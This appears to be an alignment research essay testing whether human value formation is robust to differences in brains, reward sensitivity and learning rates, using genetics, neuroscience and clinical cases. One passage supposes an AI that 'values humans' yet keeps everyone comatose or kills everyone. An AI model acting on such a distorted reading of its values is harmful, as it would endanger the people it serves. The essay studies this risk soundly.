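Whether values seem robust also depends on how much detail is used to describe them. "Has human values" is so coarse that it fits both someone who would give nearly all her spare money to relatives and someone who would give most of it to strangers. It also fits two people who both care about honesty and loyalty but disagree about whether to lie to protect a friend. If a change in the learning process turned one person in either pair into the other, that person's priorities would change a lot, but the coarse description would still fit.

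A coarse enough description can make almost any response function look flat. An observer who rounded outcomes to the nearest 20 would record 0 for the cubic function at *x* = 2, where the true value is 8. A coarse description can also exaggerate a change near a boundary. If we record only whether someone owns a dog, a slight increase in their fondness for dogs can move them from non-owner to owner.

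The argument from human variation risks changing its level of detail halfway through. The second premise, that people's values are broadly alike, is most plausible when those values are described coarsely. Researchers who study differences between people, for example in twin studies of values, need finer measures, because a description that fits everyone leaves them nothing to compare. If the evidence shows only that nearly everyone cares about some other people, it can't support a more specific conclusion, even if the premises are otherwise sound.

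Alignment researchers disagree about how precisely they need to specify an AI's values. In his post, Steiner asked whether the AI should learn to be prosocial towards individuals or groups, which individuals, and over what timescale. He expected different choices to produce different values, though he thought developers needed only an answer they trusted enough, not the single best one. One commenter argued that "basically any set of prosocial/human-friendly values will be sufficient" to stop an AI from killing everyone, and that developers could settle most other details as they went. On this view, value formation would need to be robust only at a coarse level to achieve the most urgent goal.

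The comment by rpglover64 gives a reason to worry about coarse labels. An AI that "values humans" might keep everyone alive but comatose, or kill everyone and preserve a record of their history. Among people, the phrase rarely needs explaining, because people who value others also share many assumptions about what a good life involves. We can't assume a machine shares them. A description precise enough to compare people may therefore be too coarse to compare people with machines.

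### The norm of reaction

Biologists use a similar idea called a norm of reaction, which describes how one of an organism's traits depends on its environment, for a given genotype (genetic make-up). *Classifying Measures of Biological Variation* traces the concept to Richard Woltereck, who proposed it in 1909. The response function instead holds experience fixed and varies the learner.

Real norms of reaction are often curved. *Epigenetic Control of Phenotypic Plasticity in the Filamentous Fungus Neurospora crassa* reports about 3,100 measurements of how fast a fungus grew at different temperatures, acidity levels, and salt and sugar concentrations. Nearly all the norms were nonlinear. Someone who measured growth over a few degrees and extended the trend in a straight line would often have been wrong about the rest of the range.

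In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin used norms of reaction to criticise a common way of reasoning about human heredity. Analysis of variance divides the variation in a trait into parts associated with genetic differences, environmental differences and the interaction between them, plus a remainder. Lewontin called this a "local analysis" because the result depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains.

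Lewontin's central point applies almost directly to the third premise. Genetic differences may account for very little of the variation in a trait because genes have only a weak effect on it, whatever the genotype, or because everyone in the population carries the same versions of the genes that matter most. An analysis of the variation cannot tell these cases apart. Range restriction leaves the same ambiguity in the human data on values.

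In one of Lewontin's diagrams, a trait increases with temperature in two genotypes, but at different rates, and the two lines cross. Averaged over all temperatures, the genotypes are equal. But in a population that lives mostly in the cold, one genotype consistently has the higher trait value. An analysis of variance there would find a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction with temperature, the opposite of what it would find over the full range.

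Another of his examples shows that removing a source of variation can make a population more varied. If two genotypes differ little at the usual temperatures and a lot at high ones, keeping every organism at one high temperature increases the total variance. By the same reasoning, giving everyone the same upbringing could make people's values more alike or less alike, and we could not tell which from the variance we see today.

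Lewontin distinguished this problem from ordinary sampling. Statisticians try to draw a representative sample from the population they care about, whereas natural selection, migration and mating patterns produced the genotypes in a natural population. *Diversity and its causes* discusses which distribution to use instead. Researchers could treat all genotypes and environments as equally common, choose whatever distribution suits their interests, or use the one that history produced. These choices could give completely different answers for the same set of genotypes. The earlier problem of choosing a reference population for learning systems has the same form.

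Thirty years later, Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, wrote that some researchers still under-appreciated several of Lewontin's correct observations. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, was more critical, arguing that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between effects and measurable factors. This hides how hard it is to identify the particular genetic and environmental factors responsible when a trait differs between genotypes. The argument from human variation also has this problem. We can observe that people differ without knowing where any of them lies on the *x*-axis, and we need those positions to plot a response function.

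### Canalization and hidden variation

The biologist Conrad Waddington studied canalization, the tendency of development to produce much the same organism despite genetic and environmental disturbances. Lewontin draws it as a set of curves that run close together and nearly flat over a middle range of environments and spread apart on either side. The flat region covers the environments most common in the species' history, and variation is much greater in new environments. A canalized trait is therefore locally but not globally robust.

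In 1998, Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist published the best-known experiments on how this might work. They studied Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins fold into the right shape. According to *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Hsp90 interacts directly or indirectly with about 10% of an organism's proteins.

*Hsp90 Inhibitors and the Reduction of Anti-Cancer Drug Resistance* describes how Rutherford and Lindquist studied fruit flies with one mutated copy of *Hsp83*, the gene for Hsp90, which reduced their Hsp90 function. A small proportion of these flies had abnormalities, in several parts of the body. The researchers bred from the abnormal flies for several generations, until nearly all of the flies had the abnormality. It persisted even after the researchers restored normal Hsp90. A drug that inhibits Hsp90 gave similar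 results.

As *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* explains, the mutation in *Hsp83* produced different abnormalities in different strains of flies, depending on their other genes. The flies already carried genetic variants that could change their bodies, but these had no visible effect while Hsp90 worked normally. Selective breeding presumably combined enough of these variants in the same flies to produce the abnormality even with normal Hsp90. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* reports that impairing Hsp90 also revealed hidden genetic variation in later experiments on yeast and the plant *Arabidopsis*.

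A biologist who examined the original flies before anyone had interfered with Hsp90 would have found genetic differences between flies with normal wings and eyes. She might have concluded that these differences did not affect a fly's shape, which was true when Hsp90 was normal but false for some flies in which it was impaired. Hsp90 corresponds to the shared feature *F* in the earlier statistical example, where a feature common to the whole group cancels the effect of its members' differences. No comparison among the original flies could have revealed Hsp90's role, but an experiment that impaired it did.

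Natural selection can make such a population look even more robust. Selection does not act on a variant while Hsp90 hides its effects, so hidden variants can accumulate, but it tends to remove harmful variants that Hsp90 cannot hide. The variants that remain are therefore partly those that Hsp90 can buffer, which makes them a biased sample of the variants that could arise.

Development in these experiments was still robust to some damage. Before selective breeding began, only a small proportion of the flies with reduced Hsp90 had abnormalities. But *Organismal Roles of Hsp90* notes that flies die if both copies of the gene carry the same point mutation, so the severity of a change matters here as much as which feature changes.

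Biologists first thought Hsp90 was a general buffer that suppresses the effects of genetic variation throughout the organism. But *Developmental Plasticity and Robustness of a Nematode Mouth-Form Polyphenism* cites evidence that Hsp90 not only helps proteins fold but also helps produce small RNA molecules that may silence harmful gene variants. The lesson about inference depends only on the finding that impairing Hsp90 changed which genetic differences had visible effects, not on the exact mechanism.

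A follow-up experiment also shows why it matters how finely we describe the outcome. Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, started with a small number of flies and bred six closely related lines for or against a deformed eye. The proportion of flies with the deformity came to differ by up to 120 times between lines, but the lines did not differ measurably in several tests of viability, lifespan and competitive fitness. A biologist who recorded only how well the flies survived and competed would have missed the difference in their eyes and called the lines alike.

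The Hsp90 experiments show that members of a population can differ genetically and still look much the same because of something they all share. But the experiments concern the bodies of flies, so they aren't evidence about values, and they give no particular reason to think that people's values depend on a similar buffer.

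## Ordinary differences between people in brain, reward and learning

The biologists who studied Hsp90 could examine a fly's eyes and test its genes. To assess the argument from human variation, we similarly need to know how much people's learning processes differ (P1), how much their values differ (P2), and whether the two are related (P3). Researchers can measure brain size very accurately but have had much more trouble measuring reward sensitivity and learning rate.

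### Brain size and shape

Ritchie, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain*, analysed scans of 5,216 adults in Britain, aged 44 to 77. The women's brains averaged 1,116 cm³, with a standard deviation of 90, and the men's averaged 1,234 cm³, with a standard deviation of 98. In both sexes the standard deviation is about 8% of the average. Some small structures vary more relative to their size. The left nucleus accumbens, part of the reward circuitry, averaged 0.49 cm³ in women with a standard deviation of 0.11, or 22% of the average, although some of that variation is probably measurement error.

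*Normative brain size variation and brain shape diversity in humans* (Reardon, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that brain size can vary almost twofold among typically developing people of the same age. The study's 2,904 scans of children and young adults also show that larger brains have relatively more cortex in frontal and parietal networks that combine information from other areas, and relatively less in sensory, motor and limbic areas (limbic areas are involved in emotion and motivation). Because size and proportions change together, it is hard to separate their effects by comparing people.

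A twofold difference in cerebral volume is large within one species but small across primates. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compares 14 primate species whose cerebral volumes differ about 350-fold. The average cortical surface area is 1,555 cm² in humans and 11 cm² in the galago, a small nocturnal primate. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, a twofold difference covers about 12% of that 350-fold range.

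We can at least be confident that the differences between people are real. Researchers test a measure's reliability by measuring the same people twice and calculating an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of results agree perfectly and close to 0 if differences between people do not persist. *Multisite test–retest reliability and compatibility of brain metrics derived from FreeSurfer* reports values of 0.99 for total cortical surface area and above 0.97 for the volume inside the skull.

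### Reward sensitivity

Psychologists measure reward sensitivity with questionnaires, games and brain scans. One widely used questionnaire, the Behavioural Activation Scale, covers how good people feel when they get what they want, how hard they pursue it, and how impulsively they seek fun. Respondents rate their agreement with each item on a four-point scale. The scores can rank people, but they have no natural zero, so we cannot say that one person is twice as sensitive to reward as another.

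The scores are also only moderately stable. *Multidimensional assessments of impulsivity in women with bulimia nervosa, bipolar disorders* gives reliabilities of 0.44 to 0.67 for the parts of the Chinese version. The part about responsiveness to reward, which seems most relevant to the argument, is the least reliable.

*The reward and punishment responsivity and motivation questionnaire (RPRM-Q)* argues that behavioural tasks may be a poor way to measure how people respond to rewards, because their responses depend on what the rewards mean to them. A few points in a computer game may matter to one player and bore another, even if both would enjoy the same dinner.

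In these games, researchers usually estimate how strongly rewards influence a player's choices. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports a reliability of 0.52 for this estimate among 47 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.70. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* reports only 0.34 among people who were tested repeatedly.

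Practice can also change the estimate greatly. In an experiment described in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, average estimated sensitivity to reward and punishment rose almost threefold between the first session and the second, three days later, then levelled off. The players had probably learned how the game worked, since their reward circuitry is unlikely to have changed that much in three days.

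Brain scans measure the circuitry more directly. In one method, researchers inject a radioactive tracer that the brain processes much like a precursor of dopamine, a chemical messenger that plays a large part in learning from reward. How quickly the tracer builds up in the striatum, deep in the brain, indicates how fast the person can make dopamine. *Regulation of dopaminergic function* reports an average rate of 0.014 per minute in a very small sample, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 and a reliability of 0.83. *An automatic analysis framework for FDOPA PET neuroimaging* found a reliability of 0.81 for the associative part of the striatum but only 0.42 for the limbic part, which has more to do with reward.

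If questionnaires and dopamine scans measured the same trait, their results should agree. Van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity*, gave both to 94 healthy volunteers and found correlations of 0.16 to 0.18, which were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The data were about equally likely whether or not a positive correlation existed. Unreliable measures weaken correlations, but even if both had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true one of about 0.36, and the questionnaire would account for only about 13% of the variation in dopamine synthesis.

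So people probably do differ in reward sensitivity, but a person who scores high on one measure of it may well score low on another.

### Learning rates

Researchers estimate learning rates from people's choices. A simple model assumes that a person keeps an expected value *V* for each option and updates it after each outcome:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is the reward the person received, *r* − *V* is the surprise, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose someone expects 0.5 from the left-hand box and finds a coin worth 1. If α is 0.2, the new expectation is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If α is 0.8, it is 0.9.

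Nobody can observe *V*, so the model also needs a rule that turns expectations into choices. A common one gives the probability of choosing left as:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*V*_left − *V*_right)))

A person with a high β nearly always picks the option with the higher expected value, while a person with a low β chooses more randomly. Suppose β is 5 and the expectation for the right-hand box is still 0.5. Under the model, the probability that the person chooses left again is then 62% if α is 0.2 and 88% if α is 0.8. Choosing left again is therefore slight evidence for the higher learning rate. Researchers repeat the calculation for every choice and look for the values of α and β that make the whole sequence most likely.

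A change in one number can partly offset a change in the other. With an α of 0.2 and a β of 20, the model also predicts 88%, so we could not use this one choice to distinguish a fast learner from a slow learner who acts more consistently on small differences. A long series of choices helps to distinguish them, though not always completely.

Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested whether a learning rate estimated in this way belongs to the person or to the task. They gave three learning tasks to 291 people aged 8 to 30, all in one session:

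- In the butterfly task, players learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct answer earned a reward 70% of the time.
- In the box task, one of two boxes contained a coin 75% of the time and the other never did. The boxes swapped roles without warning.
- In the memory task, players learned which of three buttons went with each picture. The feedback was always accurate, but the number of pictures varied.

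The average learning rate from good outcomes was 0.22 (SD 0.09) in the butterfly task, 0.77 (SD 0.11) in the box task and 0.07 (SD 0.18) in the memory task. Learning rates differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

People's rankings were still consistent across tasks to some extent. Those with higher learning rates from good outcomes in the butterfly task tended to have higher ones in the other two tasks, but rates in the box task did not predict rates in the memory task. For learning from bad outcomes, rates in these two tasks were, if anything, negatively related. In the box task, this rate fell with age until about 13 to 15 and then rose again, while in the memory task it kept rising until early adulthood.

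Eckstein and colleagues also checked whether their method could have detected stable learning rates. They simulated players who used the same settings in all three tasks, and the method detected the consistency. Most correlations among real people were significantly lower than those among the simulated players, so a noisy method cannot fully explain the low correlations.

Differences between the tasks may explain this. In the box task, the boxes swap roles without warning, so a good player revises expectations quickly. But an empty box is weak evidence, because even the right box is empty a quarter of the time. In the memory task, an error always shows that the choice was wrong. People seem to adjust their learning to what the situation rewards. If so, the estimated rate is partly a result of the learning process rather than one of its fixed features. We would want to compare whatever governs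 this adjustment, which a single task does not measure.

Learning rates are not very stable even when people repeat the same task. The 47-person study of reward sensitivity found reliabilities of 0.60 for learning from rewards and 0.63 for learning from punishments. In the repeated game, they were 0.23 for wins and 0.53 for losses. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* retested 57 people after at least ten days. Most of its measures had reliabilities between 0.4 and 0.77, but the reliability of the learning rate from punishment was −0.45, so people with high rates at first tended to have low rates at the retest.

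Reliability is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people, so it can be low because the instrument is noisy or because people hardly differ. The second possibility would be just as bad for the argument from human variation, because P1 requires real differences for values to be robust against.

The following comparison uses the averages and standard deviations above to set someone two standard deviations below the average against someone two above it:

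| Measure | Low | High | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume, women (cm³) | 936 | 1,295 | 1.4 |
| Left nucleus accumbens, women (cm³) | 0.27 | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| Dopamine synthesis (per minute) | 0.011 | 0.017 | 1.5 |
| Learning rate, butterfly task | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Learning rate, box task | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.8 |

Measurement error inflates all of these ratios. For learning rates, the ratio also depends on the task, so the same experiment could fairly be reported as showing that people differ tenfold or less than twofold. (In the memory task the standard deviation is larger than the average, so the calculation makes no sense.) P1 is therefore true, but brain size is the only one of these measures for which we know with much confidence how far typical people differ.

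### How much people's values differ

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a survey in which people rate how important values such as security, achievement and benevolence are to them. In his model, the values form a circle in which neighbouring values tend to go together and those on opposite sides tend to conflict.

Schwartz and Anat Bardi argued in 2001 that people in different countries rank these values in much the same order. This gives P2 some support, but individuals can disagree a lot even when countries share the same average ranking. Suppose that in every country people give benevolence an average rating of 5 and power an average of 3, that both ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that they are unrelated. Every country would then have the same average ranking, yet about one person in six would care more about power than about benevolence.

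Twin studies look at differences between individuals. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* explains that the usual method attributes the variance in a trait to genes, the environment that twins share, and everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

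For example, *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* attributes 32% of the variance in altruism to genes, 8% to the shared environment and 60% to everything else. Under the model, identical twins have all of the genetic and shared-environment parts in common, so their scores should correlate at about 0.40. Fraternal twins have all of the shared-environment part in common but only half of the genetic part, so their scores should correlate at about 0.24. Researchers use the observed correlations to estimate the percentages. These estimates can be imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the 32% genetic share runs from 11% to 46%.

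The same study puts the genetic share at 25% for trust in other people, 30% for social dominance orientation (roughly, a preference for hierarchy between groups) and 32% for right-wing authoritarianism. Other values seem more heritable. *The winding roads to adulthood* reports 53% for concern about the environment, compared with an average of 34% across the traits it studied in young adults.

These percentages don't measure how widely values vary. If everyone scored between 49 and 51 on a 100-point scale of concern for strangers, genes could still account for 32% of the differences. Lewontin pointed out that a heritability estimate also applies only to the population studied. So twin studies cannot determine whether P2 is true, which still depends on how finely we describe values.

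They do bear on P3. If genes account for 32% of the variance in altruism, a person one standard deviation above average in genetic disposition will score, on average, about 0.57 standard deviations above the mean. But heritability does not measure the effect of the learning process. Genes for appearance might affect how other people treat a child, which changes her experience but not how she learns. Illness or poor nutrition might change how she learns without changing her experience.

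### Whether learning and values go together

A direct test of P3 would measure both the learning process and the values of the same people. If a value is a lasting preference that guides choices, patience may be one. It can be measured by how much less someone cares about a reward because it comes later. *Individual Differences in Dopamine Are Associated with Reward Discounting in Clinical Groups* used scans of 144 people to compare patience with the availability of one family of dopamine receptors. It found no association in healthy adults. It also found none between receptor availability and willingness to take a chance on a reward, and results for willingness to make a physical effort were inconsistent across ages. A meta-analysis of 12 samples, with 307 people in total, also found little relation between dopamine and patience in healthy people, but found correlations in several clinical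 groups.

Similarly, van den Bosch and colleagues found correlations of −0.01 to −0.05 between dopamine synthesis and impulsivity among 66 of their volunteers. The data were about six times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was one.

These results favour P3 a little, but they are imprecise, because with 144 people a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.16. Dopamine is also only one part of the reward circuitry. It may affect how strongly people learn from rewards in general, while other circuits determine which experiences are rewarding, and those circuits could matter more for what people come to value.

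*Amygdala and cingulate structure is associated with stereotype on sex-role* links structural differences in these brain regions to people's attitudes about the roles of men and women. But we can't tell from this correlation which came first, because years of experience can change both the brain and attitudes.

Genetic evidence is easier to interpret because attitudes cannot change the genes a person inherits. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) calculated a score from many genetic variants associated with neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. The score's association with values followed a wave around Schwartz's circle, falling gradually from most positive at one point to most negative on the opposite side. So inherited differences in emotional disposition seem to shift a person's priorities in an orderly way. The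 result does not show whether this happens through reward circuitry, some other part of the learning process, or experience.

Learning rates would be the hardest feature to relate to values. The learning rate for wins in the repeated game had a reliability of 0.23. With reliability that low, the estimated slope would on average be less than a quarter of the true slope, so a result close to zero would provide almost no evidence for or against P3.

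### Miller's objection to shard theory

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory. The theory assumes that most brain circuits learn from scratch, starting from mostly random connections, and that genes supply some fairly crude reward circuitry. Miller called this a relatively "Blank Slate" theory and objected that moral, political and religious values are all heritable to some degree, and that families seem to have surprisingly little effect on many traits. Genes also influence the wiring of the whole cortex, not only the reward circuitry.

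Miller also thought the theory predicts the wrong pattern over a lifetime. If genes only set up the reward system and experience shapes everything else, he argued, heritability should fall as people get older. It often rises. For intelligence he cited estimates of about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood, and he mentioned a study in which the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven.

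Turner replied that Miller had misunderstood the assumption. Shard theory does not require everyone to have the same reward circuitry, and that circuitry can differ between the sexes or become active at different ages. Genes can also influence how the cortex develops without building in a circuit for recognising dogs or for deciding how boldly to flirt. Turner added that the assumption was not essential to his account of how reinforcement builds values, but that if it were false, he would give that account less weight and look for other ways values arise.

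Turner's reply succeeds against an argument that rests on heritability alone. A gene that makes smiles slightly more rewarding could lead people to value company more, and a twin study would then show that sociability is heritable. The study would show the same result if genes built a preference for company directly into the cortex.

Rising heritability need not be a problem for shard theory either. A child who enjoys company a little more than other children do will seek it out, which gives her more rewarding experiences with people and strengthens the preference. The effect of a small genetic difference could grow for years in this way.

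But this explanation needs evidence for each value, and it fails in at least one case. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* compared adolescent and adult twins to test the prediction that genetic differences grow as people choose their own surroundings. Authoritarian attitudes did vary more among adults, but the increase came from environments that twins share. This is also the opposite of the pattern Miller described. In the study that included altruism, the shared environment accounted for 30% of the variance in authoritarianism, almost as much as genes did.

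The dispute matters for P3 because the two accounts give different reasons why people's values are alike. If Miller is right that genes shape values in detail, people may have similar values largely because they have similar genomes. That similarity would then be little evidence about the values of a learner without those genes, even if ordinary differences in reward sensitivity or learning rate had no effect on people's values.

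On Turner's account, a learner would not need a detailed genetic plan to acquire human-like values. But Turner explains heritable differences in values by differences in reward circuitry, which affect what people come to care about. The more of the heritability these differences explain, the more sensitive value formation must be to the source of reward, even within the human range.

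## Extreme human cases and evidence from other mammals

Some people differ from everyone else far more than typical people differ from one another. They include people who have never seen or never felt pain, people who lost part of the brain in infancy, and people who take drugs that act on reward learning. Including them widens the range of variation in the sample, and a few differ in features that nearly everyone else shares. For each case we need to know which feature differs, by how much, and whether the person's values also differ or only their behaviour.

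### The argument from blindness

Pope argued that value formation "can't be that sensitive" because people born blind still acquire human values. He gave three reasons for treating blindness as a large change. Blind people lack any built-in rewards for visual experiences. Their visual cortex takes on other functions. And evolution probably could not have adapted value formation to blindness, because blind people were so disadvantaged in ancestral conditions.

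The third reason is that natural selection had little opportunity to give people a backup method of acquiring values for use when sight fails. But it could still have favoured brains that cope with many kinds of damage, and a machine might lack that ability.

Blindness also changes the learning process less than it first appears to. If the fault is in the eyes, the brain may start out with normal architecture and reward circuitry. A circuit that rewards the sight of a smile could be present but never receive the signal that activates it. The visual cortex takes on other functions because it receives different input. Much of this is a change in experience, which the response function holds fixed. Blind people are therefore good evidence that ordinary values can develop from very unusual experience, but weaker evidence about unusual learning processes.

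The best-known experiments on blindness and social understanding concern theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and feel. In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, Pascual-Leone, Bedny and Saxe (2009) scanned adults while they listened to stories about a person's beliefs, physical representations such as photographs, or bodily sensations such as hunger. The same brain regions responded more to the stories about beliefs in both sighted adults and adults blind from birth, even when the belief came from something a character had seen.

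These results are about understanding people, which is different from caring about them. A skilled con artist, for example, reasons very well about other minds. The brain scans therefore don't add much support to Pope's claim that blind people have human values, though at a coarse level of description the claim hardly needs it.

Results from children are more mixed. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, tested whether children aged 7 to 10 could tell that someone holds a false belief. The 23 totally blind children scored significantly lower than the 60 sighted ones, and 33 children with legal blindness, a less complete loss of sight, scored in between. The size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability. By contrast, *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* reports that visually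 impaired children showed an effective theory of mind on verbal tasks suited to them, although many of the children were old enough that the tests could have missed an early delay.

The cause of the blindness may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, recent studies find delays mainly in children whose blindness has a neural cause, while children with purely ocular blindness do as well as sighted children. This fits poorly with Pope's argument, because the delays appear mainly in the children with the clearest changes to the brain itself. However, whatever damaged these children's visual system may also have damaged other brain areas.

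Blind children also keep a great deal of social experience. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* suggests that they may rely more on language to make up for the faces and gestures they cannot see. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review of sensory experience in early development, reports that parents of blind infants are often more explicit about their own feelings and intentions. MIT News noted in its coverage of the scans of blind adults that researchers do not know whether genes alone organise the brain regions for theory of mind or whether those regions depend on other experience, such as language.

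In the earlier example of the friend who smiles at a joke, a blind joker would miss the smile but could hear the laugh. Suppose a child comes to value company as long as at least one of three signals is rewarding: a smile, a friendly voice or a touch. A blind child would still come to value company, because voices and touch remain. The child could lose any two of the signals but not all three, and studying blind people alone could not show us that limit.

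### One hemisphere, or no pain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. This changes the brain's architecture far more than ordinary variation in brain size does. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain*, scanned six adults who had the operation between the ages of three months and 11 years, and compared them with 1,482 healthy people. Within each of the brain's usual networks, activity in different regions rose and fell together about as closely as it does in a healthy hemisphere. Activity in different networks was more closely linked than usual, and four of the six patients were above the 95th percentile of the healthy group on this measure.

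Normal brain networks do not guarantee normal values, but a later study measured something closer to values. In *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021) gave questionnaires and tests to four adults, three of whom had lost the right hemisphere and one the left. All four scored in the average range for perceiving and reasoning about emotions. Two of the three without a right hemisphere reported unusually high empathy. The four made small talk and laughed at the experimenters' jokes, though all described some difficulty in everyday social life, such as having few friends or misreading non-verbal signals.

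Kliemann and colleagues chose these people partly for how well they had turned out. Participants needed normal intelligence and the ability to complete a long set of tests, and the study excluded anyone with autism, psychosis, alcoholism or a past suicide attempt. So the study shows that a person can have ordinary social feelings with one hemisphere, but not how often this happens. Two of the four had their final operation at ages 15 and 20, when many of their values had presumably already formed.

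Hemispherectomy is also a less extreme change than its size suggests. It halves the amount of cortex but leaves most kinds of component in place, because the two hemispheres are roughly mirror images. The remaining hemisphere has its own copy of much of the same machinery, including reward circuitry.

People born unable to feel pain lack one source of reward, if we count punishment as negative reward. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006) traced the condition in three families from northern Pakistan to mutations in a single gene, which disable a channel that pain-sensing nerves use to send signals. The affected people were otherwise healthy. The change is unusually precise because the brain may still be able to learn normally from punishment but never receives one of the most important kinds.

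If concern for others grew entirely out of one's own pain, these people should not care when someone else is hurt. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared patients with healthy people on three tasks. The patients gave normal ratings when they read or heard descriptions of painful situations, and they were about as ready as the healthy people to infer pain from a face. But when they watched videos of painful events in which the victim showed no visible or audible reaction, their ratings of the pain were lower and more variable, and they had weaker aversive reactions.

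A low rating may only reflect a misjudgment of how much something hurts, which even a kind person can make. The weaker aversive reactions are closer to a difference in values. *The Anatomy of Suffering* cites these patients as people with blunted responses to others' pain, while *Is pain the price of empathy?* concludes that a person can feel empathy for pain without normal experience of it. Both descriptions are fair, because the result depended on whether the patients had emotional cues.

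More empathetic patients also judged others' pain to be greater, whereas healthy people's judgements were unrelated to their empathy. In a scanning study that Nicolas Danziger and colleagues published in 2009, empathetic patients also showed more activity in midline regions involved in taking another person's perspective. According to the magazine The Psychologist, the researchers suggested that the patients were using perspective-taking to compensate for sensations they could not simulate. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the same possibility, and adds that a brain that grows up without pain may develop differently. The patients' concern for others may therefore be similar to healthy people's but depend on a different process.

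*Walking a fine line* reports this link with empathy in regions including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Damage to that region early in life has much worse effects than the absence of pain.

### Early damage to the prefrontal cortex

In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two adults with prefrontal damage from infancy. A vehicle had run over the first, a 20-year-old woman, when she was 15 months old. The second, a 23-year-old man, had lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months, when surgeons removed a tumour. Both had normal intelligence, but they lied constantly, stole, threatened or assaulted people, neglected their own children and showed no remorse. Their parents were college-educated, had stable homes and devoted a lot of time to them, and their siblings were socially well adapted.

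The patients had particular trouble learning from consequences. In a card game, they kept choosing decks that paid well at once but lost more over time. After enough losses, healthy players begin to sweat slightly before a risky choice. These two patients never did, although they sweated normally in response to a sudden loud noise. Parents, teachers and treatment centres had tried rewards, punishments and instruction for years with little success.

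People who suffer similar damage as adults often make terrible decisions and behave inappropriately, but the Iowa team had studied more than 25 of them and found that they generally did not steal or attack people. They could still explain moral rules and solve social problems on paper. The two patients with early damage could not, and they approached moral dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as a typical ten-year-old would. The neurologists raised the natural possibility that patients damaged as adults have social and moral knowledge that they fail to use, while the early patients never acquired it. If so, early damage disrupts value formation itself, whereas damage in adulthood mainly disrupts behaviour.

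Later work tested moral judgement more directly. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found that people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged during development were more willing to approve of self-serving acts that broke moral rules or hurt others. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts at a normal rate. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes a patient with early damage who thought it fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. Because these are judgements about what is acceptable, impulsiveness is less likely to explain them than to explain theft.

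There are few cases, and doctors are more likely to hear about an early injury if the person later gets into trouble, so people with the same injury and uneventful lives may be missing from the literature. An earlier report described two other adults whose moral development had stopped at an immature stage after early damage to both frontal lobes, and both had come to psychiatrists because of severely aberrant behaviour. Later Iowa research found that outcomes varied somewhat, and that people with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes did not show the same pattern, so brain injury and a difficult childhood are not enough to explain it. Location within the frontal lobes seems to matter too. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, a case report that reviews earlier ones, reports that damage towards the upper sides was less incapacitating than damage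 to the lower and middle parts.

The man who lost part of his right frontal lobe and one of the people in the 2021 hemispherectomy study both had surgery on the right side at three months. The second man lost the use of his entire right hemisphere, yet he scored in the average range on the emotional tests and reported high empathy. Selection may explain why he fared better, since researchers chose him partly because he functioned well and may have noticed the first man because he did not. Or a damaged hemisphere may interfere with the healthy one in a way that an absent hemisphere cannot. In either case, the amount of missing brain is a poor predictor of the effect on values.

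### Learning from reward and punishment

Another reader in Pope's comment thread suggested that sociopaths' reward circuitry may give them very different values from other people even when their experiences are similar. Clinicians usually call the condition psychopathy and diagnose it from traits such as callousness and lack of remorse, together with a history of antisocial behaviour. In 1986, the psychologists Joseph Newman and David Kosson had offenders learn which numbers to respond to and which to ignore. When right responses earned money and wrong ones lost it, psychopathic offenders made more wrong responses than other offenders. When the game involved only losses, they did as well as the others, so their difficulty while pursuing a reward was not a simple insensitivity to punishment.

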